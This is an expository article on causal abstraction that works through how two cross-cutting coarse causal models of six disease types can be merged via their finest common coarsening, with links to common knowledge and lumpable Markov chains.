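# Common coarsenings of two cross-cutting causal models and what they discard

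## Causal models, abstraction maps and cross-cutting categories

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that can be used to predict what happens both when the system is left alone and when someone intervenes to change part of it. A system usually has many such models. A physicist can describe a litre of gas by the motions of about 10^22 molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and for most purposes prefers the latter. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simpler causal model still gives correct predictions about interventions.

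Most of that theory compares one detailed model with one simpler model. But two simplified models of the same system can each separate cases that the other groups together, so that neither is a more detailed version of the other. For example, a surgeon might sort six diseases by the scars they leave, while an epidemiologist sorts the same six by how easily they spread. Both specialists may still be able to reach the same simpler model by merging some of their categories, but they would lose distinctions that one of them cared about.

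### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes and some noise. The noise comes from outside the model and has a probability distribution. No chain of causes leads back to where it started. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) use this last condition to solve the model. Given a value for the noise, they evaluate the functions in order, causes before effects, and get exactly one state of the system. The distribution of the noise then gives a probability to every state. In *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of definitions, Zennaro (2022) adds that the model should have finitely many variables with finitely many values, so that a table of probabilities can represent each variable's function and noise.

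Here is a model small enough to check by hand. A disease comes in six types, numbered 1 to 6 and equally likely. A patient may recover, may have scars afterwards, and may infect someone else. The type T is the roll of a fair die. Recovery R happens when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below a threshold that depends only on T. Scarring S and contagion C follow the same pattern, each with its own random number and its own thresholds. Each threshold is then simply the probability of the outcome:

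| Type | Recovery | Scarring | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The three random numbers are independent, so the three outcomes are independent of one another given the type.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Setting T to 2 is usually written do(T = 2), and an experimenter might do this by infecting a laboratory animal with type 2. Setting a variable differs from observing it. Among patients who recover, types 5 and 6 make up 1.6/2.8, or about 57%, because those types recover more often. If a drug makes every patient recover, which is do(R = 1), types 5 and 6 remain a third of all patients, because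 recovery does not affect the type.

### Abstraction maps and exact abstraction

An abstraction map is a function that sends each state of a finer model to a state of a coarser one. It can drop variables, bundle several variables into one, or merge values of a single variable, as when types 1 and 2 become one category, "12". Fine values that the map sends to the same coarse value are indistinguishable in the coarse model (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*).

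Merging values does no harm if the merged values have the same effects. If their effects differ, the instruction "set the coarse variable to this value" is ambiguous. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from medical history. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that changed it. Some experiments found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the reverse. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets could raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and one through HDL, and change the risk in opposite directions, so raising the total had no single definite effect.

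To exclude such cases, Rubenstein and colleagues defined an *exact transformation*, which consists of a map τ from fine states to coarse states and a map ω from the allowed fine interventions to the coarse ones. For every allowed fine intervention i, carrying out i in the fine model and translating the resulting distribution with τ must give the same distribution over coarse states as carrying out ω(i) in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must also come from at least one allowed fine intervention, and ω must preserve order, meaning that if a fine intervention j extends i by setting further variables, ω(j) must extend or equal ω(i).

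The order condition is needed because, without it, all the probabilities can match even though "do nothing" in the fine model corresponds to an intervention in the coarse one. In one of the paper's examples, two fine variables always cancel, X₂ = −X₁, and the coarse model replaces them with their sum. Without intervention, the sum is always 0, which matches setting the coarse variable to 0. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum vary as X₁ does, which is how the example's coarse variable behaves without intervention.

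For a single coarse cause and its effects, the requirement takes a form that one can test line by line. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, state it for models whose coarse values are groups, or blocks, of fine values:

P(effect lands in block b | do(a)) = P(effect lands in block b | do(block of a)).

The left side belongs to the fine model and the right side to the coarse one. The right side depends on a only through its block, so each block of effects must have the same probability under any two fine values in the same block. Conversely, if the probabilities agree throughout each block, the coarse model can use the shared value as its prediction. From here on, an *exact abstraction* is a coarser model that satisfies this condition, so its predictions under intervention do not depend on which fine state realises a coarse one.

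Whether a merger passes depends on which effects the coarse model includes. Types 1 and 2 have the same probabilities of recovery (0.3) and scarring (0.1), so merging them is harmless in a model of those two outcomes. The merger fails if the model also includes contagion, because type 1 spreads with probability 0.2 and type 2 with probability 0.6. Using the average, 0.4, would raise the same problem as in the cholesterol example, since it is correct for an even mixture of the two types but wrong for either type alone.

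### Stricter definitions

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. They take two unrelated models, give each a noise distribution that puts all its weight on one value, and allow only the empty intervention. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, because the map only has to send one state to one state. They then propose a sequence of stricter definitions.

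A *uniform transformation* must work for every distribution of the fine model's noise, with the coarse distribution chosen to match. In the six-type model, types 1 and 2 both recover when a random number is below 0.3, so merging them (with contagion left out) works however that number is distributed. If type 2 instead recovered when the number was above 0.7, its probability of recovery would still be 0.3 and the merger would still be exact. But the merger would not be uniform, because if the number were always 0.1, type 1 would always recover and type 2 never would.

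Their next notion, plain *abstraction*, removes the free choice of ω. The map on states now determines which coarse intervention, if any, a given fine intervention amounts to, and the map must reach every coarse state. *Strong abstraction* also requires every conceivable coarse intervention to have a fine counterpart. Beckers and Halpern give an example of an abstraction that is not strong. The fine model is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, and the coarse model contains only the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and fixing one count restricts the values the other can take.

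The narrowest notion is *constructive abstraction*, a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable depends on its own separate group of finer variables. One extra group, possibly empty, contains the variables that the coarse model omits. Beckers and Halpern expected this kind to be the most common in practice, but recoding the finer variables can easily break it. Zaghw and colleagues start from two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, that stand for two separate concepts, and recode them as Y₁, which is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, and Y₂, which equals X₂. The recoding loses no information, but recovering the first concept now requires both Y₁ and Y₂, and recovering the second also requires Y₂, so the two concepts no longer have separate groups. Setting the first concept to 0 would mean copying the value of Y₂ into Y₁ rather than setting Y₁ to a constant.

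Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from minor technical conditions. Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, thought this was probably wrong, and Englberger and Dhami describe exceptions in which the concepts of interest lie along directions that mix several fine variables. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report no consensus on which definition suits which situation. The choice matters little for the six diseases, because the only merging is among the values of one variable, and the probability test determines whether the result is exact.

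### Partitions

A *partition* of a set divides it into non-overlapping groups, called *blocks*, that together cover the whole set. We write 12|34|56 for the partition of the six types into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Svozil (2026), in *The Logic of Partitions and Partition Logics*, describes the philosopher David Ellerman's reading of a partition as a classification question, where two elements share a block when they get the same answer.

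One partition is *finer* than another, and the other *coarser*, if every block of the first lies inside a block of the second. Merging blocks makes a partition coarser. Ellerman (2009), in *The Logic of Partitions*, describes the same relation using *distinctions*, which are pairs of elements in different blocks. One partition is finer than another exactly when it has all the other's distinctions, so every partition counts as finer than itself. Two partitions are *cross-cutting* when each has a distinction that the other lacks.

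A *common coarsening* of two partitions is a partition that can be obtained from each of them by merging cells. The *finest common coarsening*, if it exists, is the one from which every other common coarsening can be obtained by further merging. The same terms apply to causal models, but there the values of variables are merged, and the result must itself be a causal model.

The phrase "finest common coarsening" is unambiguous, but the literature also has two opposite names for this operation on two partitions. Ellerman and Svozil, among others, rank finer partitions higher and call it the *meet*. Writers who rank coarser partitions higher call it the *join*, and use "meet" for the partition into all the overlaps. *Negation and Implication in Partition Logic* (2020) cites the textbooks of Birkhoff and Grätzer as examples of the second usage, whose ordering Ellerman considers "upside down".

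### Two models of six diseases

The surgeon's model, A, sorts the types as 12|34|56 and contains recovery and scarring. The epidemiologist's model, B, sorts them as 1|23|4|56 and contains recovery and contagion.

| Model | Category | Share of patients | Recovery | Scarring | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | not in model |
| A | 34 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | not in model |
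| A | 56 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | not in model |
| B | 1 | 1/6 | 0.3 | not in model | 0.2 |
| B | 23 | 1/3 | 0.3 | not in model | 0.6 |
| B | 4 | 1/6 | 0.3 | not in model | 0.4 |
| B | 56 | 1/3 | 0.8 | not in model | 0.7 |

Neither partition is finer than the other, because Model A separates types 2 and 3, which Model B merges, while Model B separates 1 from 2 and 3 from 4, which Model A merges. Of the fifteen pairs that the six types form, both models separate eleven and both merge one, the pair 5 and 6. The remaining three are the pairs listed above, which only one model separates.

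Both models are nevertheless exact. In model A, category 12 contains types 1 and 2, which have the same entries for recovery and scarring. Setting the type to either one therefore gives recovery with scars a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, recovery without scars 0.27, scars without recovery 0.07, and neither 0.63. Any event in A about the two outcomes is a combination of these four cases, so its probability is also the same for both types. Types 3 and 4 match each other in the same way, as do 5 and 6. In model B, the only categories with more than one member are 23 and 56. Types 2 and 3 both have recovery 0.3 and contagion 0.6, and types 5 and 6 have identical entries.

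Interventions on the outcomes cause no problems either. Forcing scars on a patient changes neither the type nor the chance of recovery, in the six-type model or in A, and A's categories keep their shares of a third each. An outcome can also be left out, because neither contagion nor scarring causes anything in this example, and Rubenstein and colleagues proved that deleting variables with no effects still gives an exact transformation. Both A and B are constructive, since the disease category depends only on the type, each remaining outcome maps to itself, and the omitted outcome goes into the extra group.

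So although A and B disagree, each specialist has sorted the types correctly for their own outcomes. Each would make errors in predicting the other's outcomes, because the surgeon's category 12 covers types with contagion 0.2 and 0.6, and the epidemiologist's category 23 covers types with scarring 0.1 and 0.5.

The two partitions have a common coarsening, because all six types can be put into a single block. But the disease variable then has only one value, so it can't be changed and has no influence on any outcome. A model is *causally nontrivial* if it has at least two variables and setting one of them changes the distribution of another. Unlike the one-block model, Model A is causally nontrivial, because moving a patient from category 12 to category 56 raises the probability of recovery from 0.3 to 0.8.

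For some cross-cutting partitions, the only common coarsening is the single block containing every element. Svozil discusses the partitions 12|34 and 13|24 of four elements. Each has only two blocks, so merging its blocks puts all four elements together. On eight elements, 12|34|56|78 and 13|24|57|68 have no block in common, but both can be coarsened to 1234|5678.

The surgeon and the epidemiologist would need a shared model in which the disease category still makes a difference to something. If there are several such models, it is not obvious that one of them is best, meaning that all the others follow from it by merging. Any model they share will drop distinctions that at least one of them had a reason to draw. The open questions are which distinctions it drops and what happens to a preference stated in terms of them.

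## Merging states until both models agree

The surgeon sorts the six types as 12|34|56 and the epidemiologist as 1|23|4|56. Suppose they want a third partition that each can reach by merging categories, leaving aside for now whether it makes a good causal model. The surgeon's categories do not distinguish types 1 and 2, so the shared partition must put them in one block. The epidemiologist's categories do not distinguish 2 and 3, so type 3 must join that block, and so must type 4, because the surgeon groups it with 3. Neither specialist's categories require merging these four types with 5 and 6, which both already group together, so the result is 1234|56.

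The shared partition merges some types that both specialists had kept apart. Both separate type 1 from type 4, for instance, but the shared partition cannot, because it must group 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4. Of the eleven pairs that both models separate, 1234|56 separates only eight. Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, a textbook of applied category theory, call such surprises *generative effects*. In one of their examples, an official combines reports from two local authorities about whether a disease could pass from an infected person to a vulnerable one. Each authority's contacts may lack a complete route, yet the combined contacts can contain one that runs through a third person.

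### The overlap graph

The same reasoning works for any two partitions. Their *overlap graph* has a node for every block of each partition and a link between any two nodes whose blocks share a state. A *connected component* of this graph consists of a node and every node that can be reached from it by following links. All the states in a component's blocks together form one block of the shared partition.

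For the two specialists, the graph has seven nodes. Type 1 links the surgeon's block 12 to the epidemiologist's block 1, and type 2 links 12 to 23. Type 3 links 34 to 23, and type 4 links 34 to 4. These five nodes form one component, covering types 1 to 4. The surgeon's 56 and the epidemiologist's 56 form the other.

The usual way to compute the components is *union-find*, which starts with each block in its own group and goes through the states once. For each state, it looks up the groups that contain the state's two blocks and merges them if they differ. It stores each group as a tree of pointers that lead to one representative, so a merge changes only one pointer. If it always attaches the smaller tree to the larger and shortens the paths it follows, the running time is nearly proportional to the number of states. The same method works for three or more partitions, with each state linking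 one block from every partition.

### Why no finer partition works

The result, J, is a partition because the two blocks that contain a given state are linked and so belong to the same component, which puts the state in exactly one block of J. J is also a common coarsening, since each original block belongs to a single component and all its states therefore end up in the same block of J.

If Q is any other common coarsening, each original block lies inside a block of Q. Two original blocks that overlap must lie inside the same block of Q, the one that contains the state they share. The blocks in a component are linked by a chain of overlaps, so they all lie inside the same block of Q. Every block of J therefore lies inside a block of Q, and merging blocks of J is enough to produce Q. This makes J the finest common coarsening. It is unique, since any two finest common coarsenings would each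 be at least as fine as the other, and so identical.

Fiske (2020), in *Combining Determinism and Indeterminism*, gives essentially this proof for any finite number of partitions, with links between states instead of blocks. The proof also works for infinitely many states, because any two states in the same component are a finite number of links apart, though the chains of links can be arbitrarily long. Fiske describes pairs of partitions of the natural numbers that have only finite blocks but merge into a single infinite one. A simple case is 01|23|45|… with 0|12|34|….

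For the surgeon and the epidemiologist, the proof leaves exactly two common coarsenings, 1234|56 and the single block 123456.

### Questions that both partitions settle

Another way to find the same partition is to ask which yes-or-no questions about the type each specialist can answer. Each question corresponds to the set of types for which the answer is yes. The surgeon can answer it from the surgeon's category if that set is a union of the surgeon's blocks. For example, the surgeon can answer "Is it type 1 or 2?" but not "Is it type 1?" The surgeon's three blocks give 2³ = 8 such sets, and the epidemiologist's four blocks give 2⁴ = 16.

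Only four sets are on both lists: the empty set, 1234, 56, and the full set of six types. The empty set and the full set give questions whose answer never varies, and the other two give the same question with yes and no swapped. So the only real question the specialists share is whether the patient has type 5 or 6.

A set is a union of blocks in each partition exactly when no link in the overlap graph leads out of it, which means it is a union of the graph's components. A question can therefore be answered from the finest common coarsening exactly when it can be answered from each partition alone. Pittel (2000), in *Where the Typical Set Partitions Meet and Join*, uses nearly the same property to define this coarsening. Every block of the coarsening is a union of blocks in each partition, and no smaller part of the block has that property.

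### Long chains

Suppose the epidemiologist had sorted the types as 1|23|45|6 instead. There are still four categories, two with one type and two with a pair. (With the recovery rates given earlier, 45 would fail as a category in an exact causal model, but only the sorting matters here.) The surgeon's categories merge 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, while the epidemiologist's merge 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. Together these merges link all six types, so the finest common coarsening is a single block and the specialists no longer share any question that distinguishes between types.

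The number of shared blocks depends on such chains, and even two very similar partitions can have only one shared block. For example, with a thousand states in a row, one partition might pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, while the other leaves the first and last states alone and pairs 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. Together they merge only 999 of the 499,500 pairs of states, so they agree on 99.8% of pairs. Yet the chain links the first state to the last, so all thousand states end up in one shared block.

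Counting the overlaps gives a better guide. If the two partitions have a and b blocks, the overlap graph starts with a + b separate nodes. Each pair of overlapping blocks adds a link, which reduces the number of components by at most one, so m links leave at least a + b − m components. *Reflected entropy in random tensor networks* (2021), a physics paper, uses the same graph to prove this inequality. The bound is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 for the original specialists and 3 + 4 − 6 = 1 after the change, and it equals the true number of components in both cases.

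The true number of blocks is higher than the bound when the graph contains loops, because a link that closes a loop joins nodes that were already connected. The earlier partitions, 12|34|56|78 and 13|24|57|68, have eight overlaps, so the bound is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. But the links form two separate loops, so the blocks 1234 and 5678 remain. If 1|23|45|67|8 replaces the second partition, the two partitions differ on seven pairs of states instead of eight, but the links form a single chain and only one block remains.

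Two partitions chosen at random often have no common coarsening except the one that puts every element in a single block. A set of six elements has 203 partitions, which form 41,209 ordered pairs, and this total collapse occurs in 19,905 of those pairs (48%). Pittel proved that the proportion tends to 100% as the number of elements grows.

But the result depends on how one draws the partitions. Suppose one instead drops n states independently into n bins and calls the contents of each occupied bin a block. When n is large, the common coarsening of two such partitions almost never puts all the states in one block. Krachun and Yakubovich (2016) showed in *On random partitions induced by random maps* that even its largest block typically contains a vanishing fraction of the states. Adding a third partition is enough to create a block containing a fixed share of the states, but merging them all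 into one block takes about log n partitions.

Pittel noted this contrast and doubted that the number of blocks was enough to explain it. A partition drawn uniformly at random from all partitions typically has about n/log n blocks, while the bins give about 0.63n. Much of the contrast comes from states that are alone in their block. With the bins, a state is alone with probability about 1/e, so about 1/e², or 14%, of the states are alone in both partitions and cannot be linked to any others. In a partition drawn from all partitions, a given state is alone with probability only about (log n)/n, so the expected number of states alone in both of two such partitions is about (log n)²/n, which tends to zero. Scientists do not choose their categories at random, so neither figure can be used to predict how often real models will collapse. But broad categories clearly give chains more opportunities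 to form than narrow ones do.

### The coarsening that always exists

The single block is a common coarsening of any two partitions, so we learn nothing about two models from the fact that they have a common coarsening. This is why it matters to specify the "finest" one. *Coarsening Causal DAG Models* (Madaleno, Misra and Markham, 2026) describes the operation as giving the "coarsest common coarsening", but taken literally that is always the single block.

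Requiring correct predictions excludes the single block only if the shared model keeps recovery as an outcome. In that case, types 1 and 5 cannot share a category because they recover at different rates. But the model can also merge recovering and not recovering into one outcome. That outcome has probability 1 whatever anyone does to the patient, so the model's only prediction is always correct.

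Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, raise this problem for theories of emergence, which are accounts of when a large-scale description improves on a detailed one. They point out that a map sending every detailed state to a single state passes tests of consistency. Their nontriviality condition excludes only renamings, so they also require some chosen attribute of the description to improve. Whether this rules out the single-state map depends on the attribute. If the attribute is prediction error, a model with one state has none and would count as an improvement on any detailed model that sometimes errs.

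Causal nontriviality directly rules out the single state. A disease variable with the values 1234 and 56 could at least make a difference to something, but its predictions still need checking.

### Common knowledge

In economics, *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) used the finest common coarsening to define what two people commonly know. An event is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann represented each person's information as a partition of the possible states of the world. Each person learns only which block of their partition contains the true state, and knows an event if it holds in every state in that block.

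Suppose a patient has type 1, and a laboratory tells the surgeon and the epidemiologist only their own category for the patient. Each knows how the other sorts the types. The surgeon is told "12" and so knows that the type is 1, 2 or 3. The surgeon also knows that the epidemiologist knows this, because the epidemiologist must have been told "1" or "23". But if the type were 2, the epidemiologist would have to allow for type 3, in which case the surgeon would have been told "34" and could not rule out type 4. So the surgeon cannot be sure the epidemiologist knows that the surgeon knows the type is 1, 2 or 3.

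Each additional "knows that" adds every block that overlaps the types collected so far. The table lists the types an event must include for each statement to be true when the patient has type 1.

| Statement | Epidemiologist's original categories | Changed categories, with 45 merged |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon knows the event | 12 | 12 |
| The surgeon knows that the epidemiologist knows it | 123 | 123 |
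| The surgeon knows that the epidemiologist knows that the surgeon knows it | 1234 | 1234 |
| The same with four levels of knowledge | 1234 | 12345 |
| The same with five levels | 1234 | 123456 |

With the original categories, the set stops growing at 1234, a block of the finest common coarsening. The specialists' most specific common knowledge is that the patient has one of these four types. With the changed categories, "the type is not 6" holds at the first four levels but not at the fifth, so the specialists have no common knowledge about the type.

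Aumann called a state *reachable* from the true one if a chain of overlapping blocks, taken alternately from the two partitions, leads to it. All the statements about what each person knows of the other's knowledge of an event are true exactly when the event includes every reachable state. The reachable states form the block of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) restates the link to reachability for any number of people. A theorem in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that an event is common knowledge when a person informed only of that block would know it.

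*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) also uses the version in terms of questions. For each person, it starts with the collection of events that the person's information settles as having occurred or not. An event is common knowledge if some event in both collections has occurred and guarantees it. For the patient with type 1, "the type is 1, 2, 3 or 4" is such an event. The paper is mainly about a relaxed version, in which an event need only come close to belonging to both collections.

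Aumann's theorem is that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot have different estimates of an event's probability if those estimates are common knowledge. If the first person's estimate is common knowledge, it has the same value q₁ in each of that person's blocks within the shared block that contains the true state. The probability of the event given the whole shared block is a weighted average of these estimates, so it is also q₁. By the same argument, it equals the second person's estimate q₂, so q₁ = q₂. For example, the two specialists both put the chance of recovery at 0.3 throughout 1234.

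Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ, and an event that happens in α and δ. The first person's partition is αβ|γδ and the second's is αβγ|δ. If the true state is α, the first person estimates the event's probability at 1/2 and the second at 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. But the second person cannot rule out γ, and in γ the first person could not rule out δ, where the second person would be certain of the event. The overlapping blocks αβ, αβγ and γδ connect all four states, but the second person's estimate is 1/3 in α, β and γ and 1 in δ.

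## When causal predictions survive the merging

The partition 1234|56 merges types 1 and 4, which the surgeon and the epidemiologist both keep apart. Neither had reason to check whether these two types have the same effects, so it might seem that a causal model built on the shared partition could be wrong even though both original models are right.

If two coarse models are both exact abstractions of the same fine model, their finest common coarsening is also an exact abstraction of it, as long as people can intervene freely enough.

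### The proof

The argument requires the two models to have the same variables and to differ only in how they group the values. The surgeon's model lacks contagion and the epidemiologist's lacks scarring, but we can add the missing variable to each model with a single value that covers both "yes" and "no". This changes none of their predictions, because neither scarring nor contagion causes anything. The shared model groups each variable's values by the finest common coarsening of the two original groupings. The disease has the values 1234 and 56, recovery keeps its two values because both models distinguish them, and scarring and contagion have one value each.

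For the general proof, pick any variable as the effect, and let X₁, …, Xₙ be its direct causes in the fine model. Let E be one of the effect's blocks in the shared model, and define

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(effect lands in E | do(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ)).

E is a union of A's blocks. Since A is exact, replacing a cause's value with another from the same A-block doesn't change the probabilities of those blocks or their sum, f. E is also a union of B's blocks, so replacing a value with another from the same B-block doesn't change f either.

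Suppose two values of X₁ lie in the same shared block. A chain of values connects them, and each value in the chain shares an A-block or a B-block with the next. If we hold the other causes fixed and move X₁ along the chain, f doesn't change at any step. We can do the same for each of the other causes in turn, so f depends only on which shared blocks the causes' values are in.

These probabilities give the shared model a table for each variable. If the noise in different variables is independent, the probability of any combination of coarse values is a product of entries from these tables, so the shared model predicts correctly whichever variables someone sets. If some noise affects several variables, the same argument works for each fixed value of that noise, provided that A and B are exact at every such value.

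For types 1 and 4, the chain has three steps:

| Step | Category that contains both types | Recovery | Scarring | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Surgeon's 12 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| 2 to 3 | Epidemiologist's 23 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 3 to 4 | Surgeon's 34 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 |

Only recovery stays the same throughout, because it is the only outcome in both models. Scarring changes at the step that relies on the epidemiologist's model, which doesn't include scarring, and contagion changes at the steps that rely on the surgeon's. The shared model therefore has one causal relationship, from disease group to recovery. The probability of recovery is 0.3 for disease group 1234, which has two thirds of the patients, and 0.8 for group 56, which has the remaining third. This model is causally nontrivial and exact, though if A and B had been only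 approximately exact, their errors could have added up along the chain.

### Combinations that nobody can set

The proof changes the value of one cause at a time, so it passes through combinations of values that may never occur naturally. It assumes that someone could set each combination by intervention.

Suppose a factory makes only two tablets, one with low doses of drugs X and Y and one with high doses of both. One model records only the dose of X, and another records only the dose of Y. Both are exact, because either dose identifies the tablet. But their finest common coarsening merges the two doses of X and the two doses of Y, so it treats the tablets as identical even if only one of them works. Getting from the low-dose tablet to the high-dose tablet by changing one dose at a time would require a tablet with a high dose of one drug and a low dose of the other, which the factory doesn't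 make.

If doctors could give the drugs separately, the first model would be exact only if the dose of Y made no difference, and the second only if the dose of X made none. If both models were exact, the two tablets would have the same effect, and merging them would be harmless.

### Effects that both models record

The theorem limits how much two exact models can differ. If both models record an effect with the same values, the effect's probability can depend on the cause only through their finest common coarsening. Neither the surgeon's distinction between 12 and 34 nor the epidemiologist's distinctions between 1, 23 and 4 can matter for recovery. The surgeon's distinction matters only for scarring, and the epidemiologist's distinctions matter only for contagion.

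We can use this to detect errors. Suppose a hospital found that patients with type 4 recover with probability 0.4 and patients with type 1 with probability 0.3. Neither specialist merges these two types, so each could accept the finding without changing any categories. But the recovery rate must change somewhere along the chain of merges from 1 to 4, so at least one of the two models merges types with different recovery rates.

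The theorem also rules out the worst of the collapses described earlier. The epidemiologist's changed categories, 1|23|45|6, could not belong to an exact model that includes recovery, because all six types would then have to recover at the same rate. In general, if a cause changes the probability of even one effect that both models record in the same way, the finest common coarsening of the cause has at least two blocks, however long the chains are, and the shared model is causally nontrivial.

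But both models do have to record the effect in the same way. Suppose recovery comes in three degrees, with these probabilities:

| Types | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The surgeon counts partial recovery as recovery, which gives the same 0.3 and 0.8 as before. The epidemiologist counts only full recovery, which gives 0.2 and 0.6. Both models are still exact. But the surgeon merges "partial" with "full" and the epidemiologist merges "partial" with "none", so the shared outcome has only one value. The disease still has the categories 1234 and 56, but the outcome can no longer vary with them. The same happens whenever two models divide one scale at different cut-off points.

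Two models of a system may also have no effect in common. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, simulated a population of neurons that responds to images. A horizontal bar in the image produces a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produces a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. A model relating horizontal bars to pulses is exact, as is one relating vertical bars to rhythms. But an image can contain neither bar, either one, or both. The first model merges images that differ only in the vertical bar, and the second merges images that differ only in the horizontal bar, so any common coarsening merges all the images. Neither model's grouping of the images could replace the other's. For example, if an image contains a vertical bar, the probability of a pulse is 0.8 if it also contains a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

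### Systems that change over time

The cause can also be a system's present state and the effect its next state. In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A grouping of the states is *strongly lumpable* if all the states in each block have the same probability of moving into any given block. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates this condition from a textbook by Kemeny and Snell and illustrates it with a weather model in which rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather". Strong lumpability is exactness under intervention, because the prediction holds whichever state in the block someone puts the system in. So by the theorem, the finest common coarsening of two strongly lumpable groupings is also strongly lumpable.

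*Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that, for any given grouping, the lumpable chains form a set of measure zero. A chain with randomly chosen probabilities will therefore almost certainly not be lumpable. Symmetry is one reason some chains are. If exchanging the states within a block leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, those states must have the same chances of moving to any other block.

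The opposite operation, which keeps every distinction in either model, does not always preserve exactness. It does for the six diseases, where the partition 1|2|3|4|56 is exact for all three outcomes. A system of three bits, a, b and c, is a counterexample. At each step, the next a and the next c are fair coin tosses, and the next b is the next a XOR the present c. Grouping the eight states by a is exact, because the next a is a fair coin toss whatever the present state. Grouping them by b is also exact, because the XOR of a fair coin toss with c is another fair coin toss. Grouping them by the pair (a, b) is not exact, because the next a and the next b match if the present c is 0 and differ if it is 1, and the present a and b do not determine c.

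This example contradicts a claim in *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which studies when a large-scale description of a system is self-contained in the way that software is independent of the details of its hardware. The paper calls a coarse-graining *causally closed* if, roughly, the detailed history predicts the coarse future no better than the coarse history does. It states that the causally closed coarse-grainings form a *sublattice* of all coarse-grainings. In the usual sense, a sublattice that contains two partitions must also contain their finest common coarsening and the partition into their overlaps.

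In their appendix, Rosas and colleagues restrict the claim to coarse-grainings that depend only on the present state, and they assume that the system has discrete values and is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. The three bits meet these conditions if all eight states start out equally likely, since they then stay that way. The groupings by a and by b are causally closed because each produces a sequence of fresh coin tosses. The grouping by (a, b) is not causally closed, because even its full history reveals only earlier values of c. Rosas and colleagues assert the sublattice property without proving it. For coarse-grainings in general, they check only that these are ordered and that there is a finest and a coarsest one.

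The other half of the claim can also fail, because causal closure allows predictions to use the coarse history and strong lumpability does not. Let the state be the last three tosses of a fair coin. One grouping records the newest and oldest tosses, and another records the oldest toss and whether the two newer ones match. The history of either grouping reveals every toss so far, so both are causally closed. Their finest common coarsening records only the oldest toss. The detailed state already contains the next two values of this coarsening, but the coarsening's history does not, so it is not causally closed.

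The strongly lumpable groupings of a finite chain do form a lattice, which is a weaker claim than that they form a sublattice of all partitions. *An in-reachability based classification of invariant synchrony patterns in weighted coupled cell networks* (2023) points out that a set of partitions can be a lattice without being a sublattice, because its joins and meets may differ from those among all partitions. The same paper shows that a finite ordered set is a lattice if it has a least element and any two members have a join. The strongly lumpable groupings have a least element because the grouping that keeps all states separate is always strongly lumpable. By the theorem, any two of them also have a join, which is their finest common coarsening.

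Any two strongly lumpable groupings therefore have a single coarsest common refinement that is also strongly lumpable, but it may need distinctions that neither grouping makes. For the groupings by a and by b, this refinement separates all eight states, while the pair (a, b) separates only four groups. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore describe a similar process in which physicists start with the quantities they can observe and add distinctions until the resulting states form a Markov process. They report that any set of observations has a unique coarsest refinement of this kind, and they propose it as the definition of a macrostate.

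### Predictions that are right only on average

A grouping is *weakly lumpable* if the merged process is a Markov chain for at least one distribution of starting states. In a four-state example that Rosas and colleagues adapt from earlier work, states 1 and 3 always move to 1 or 2, and states 2 and 4 always move to 3 or 4, with equal chances. Suppose we merge the states into two blocks, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. But if we set the state to 1, the next block is certain to be {1, 2}. Each of the other states also determines the next block, so the coarse model's prediction of 50% is correct only as an average over the states.

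The proof does not work for such groupings, since it relies on every state in a block having the same effects. We cannot infer from the averages over two overlapping blocks whether any two states in them are alike.

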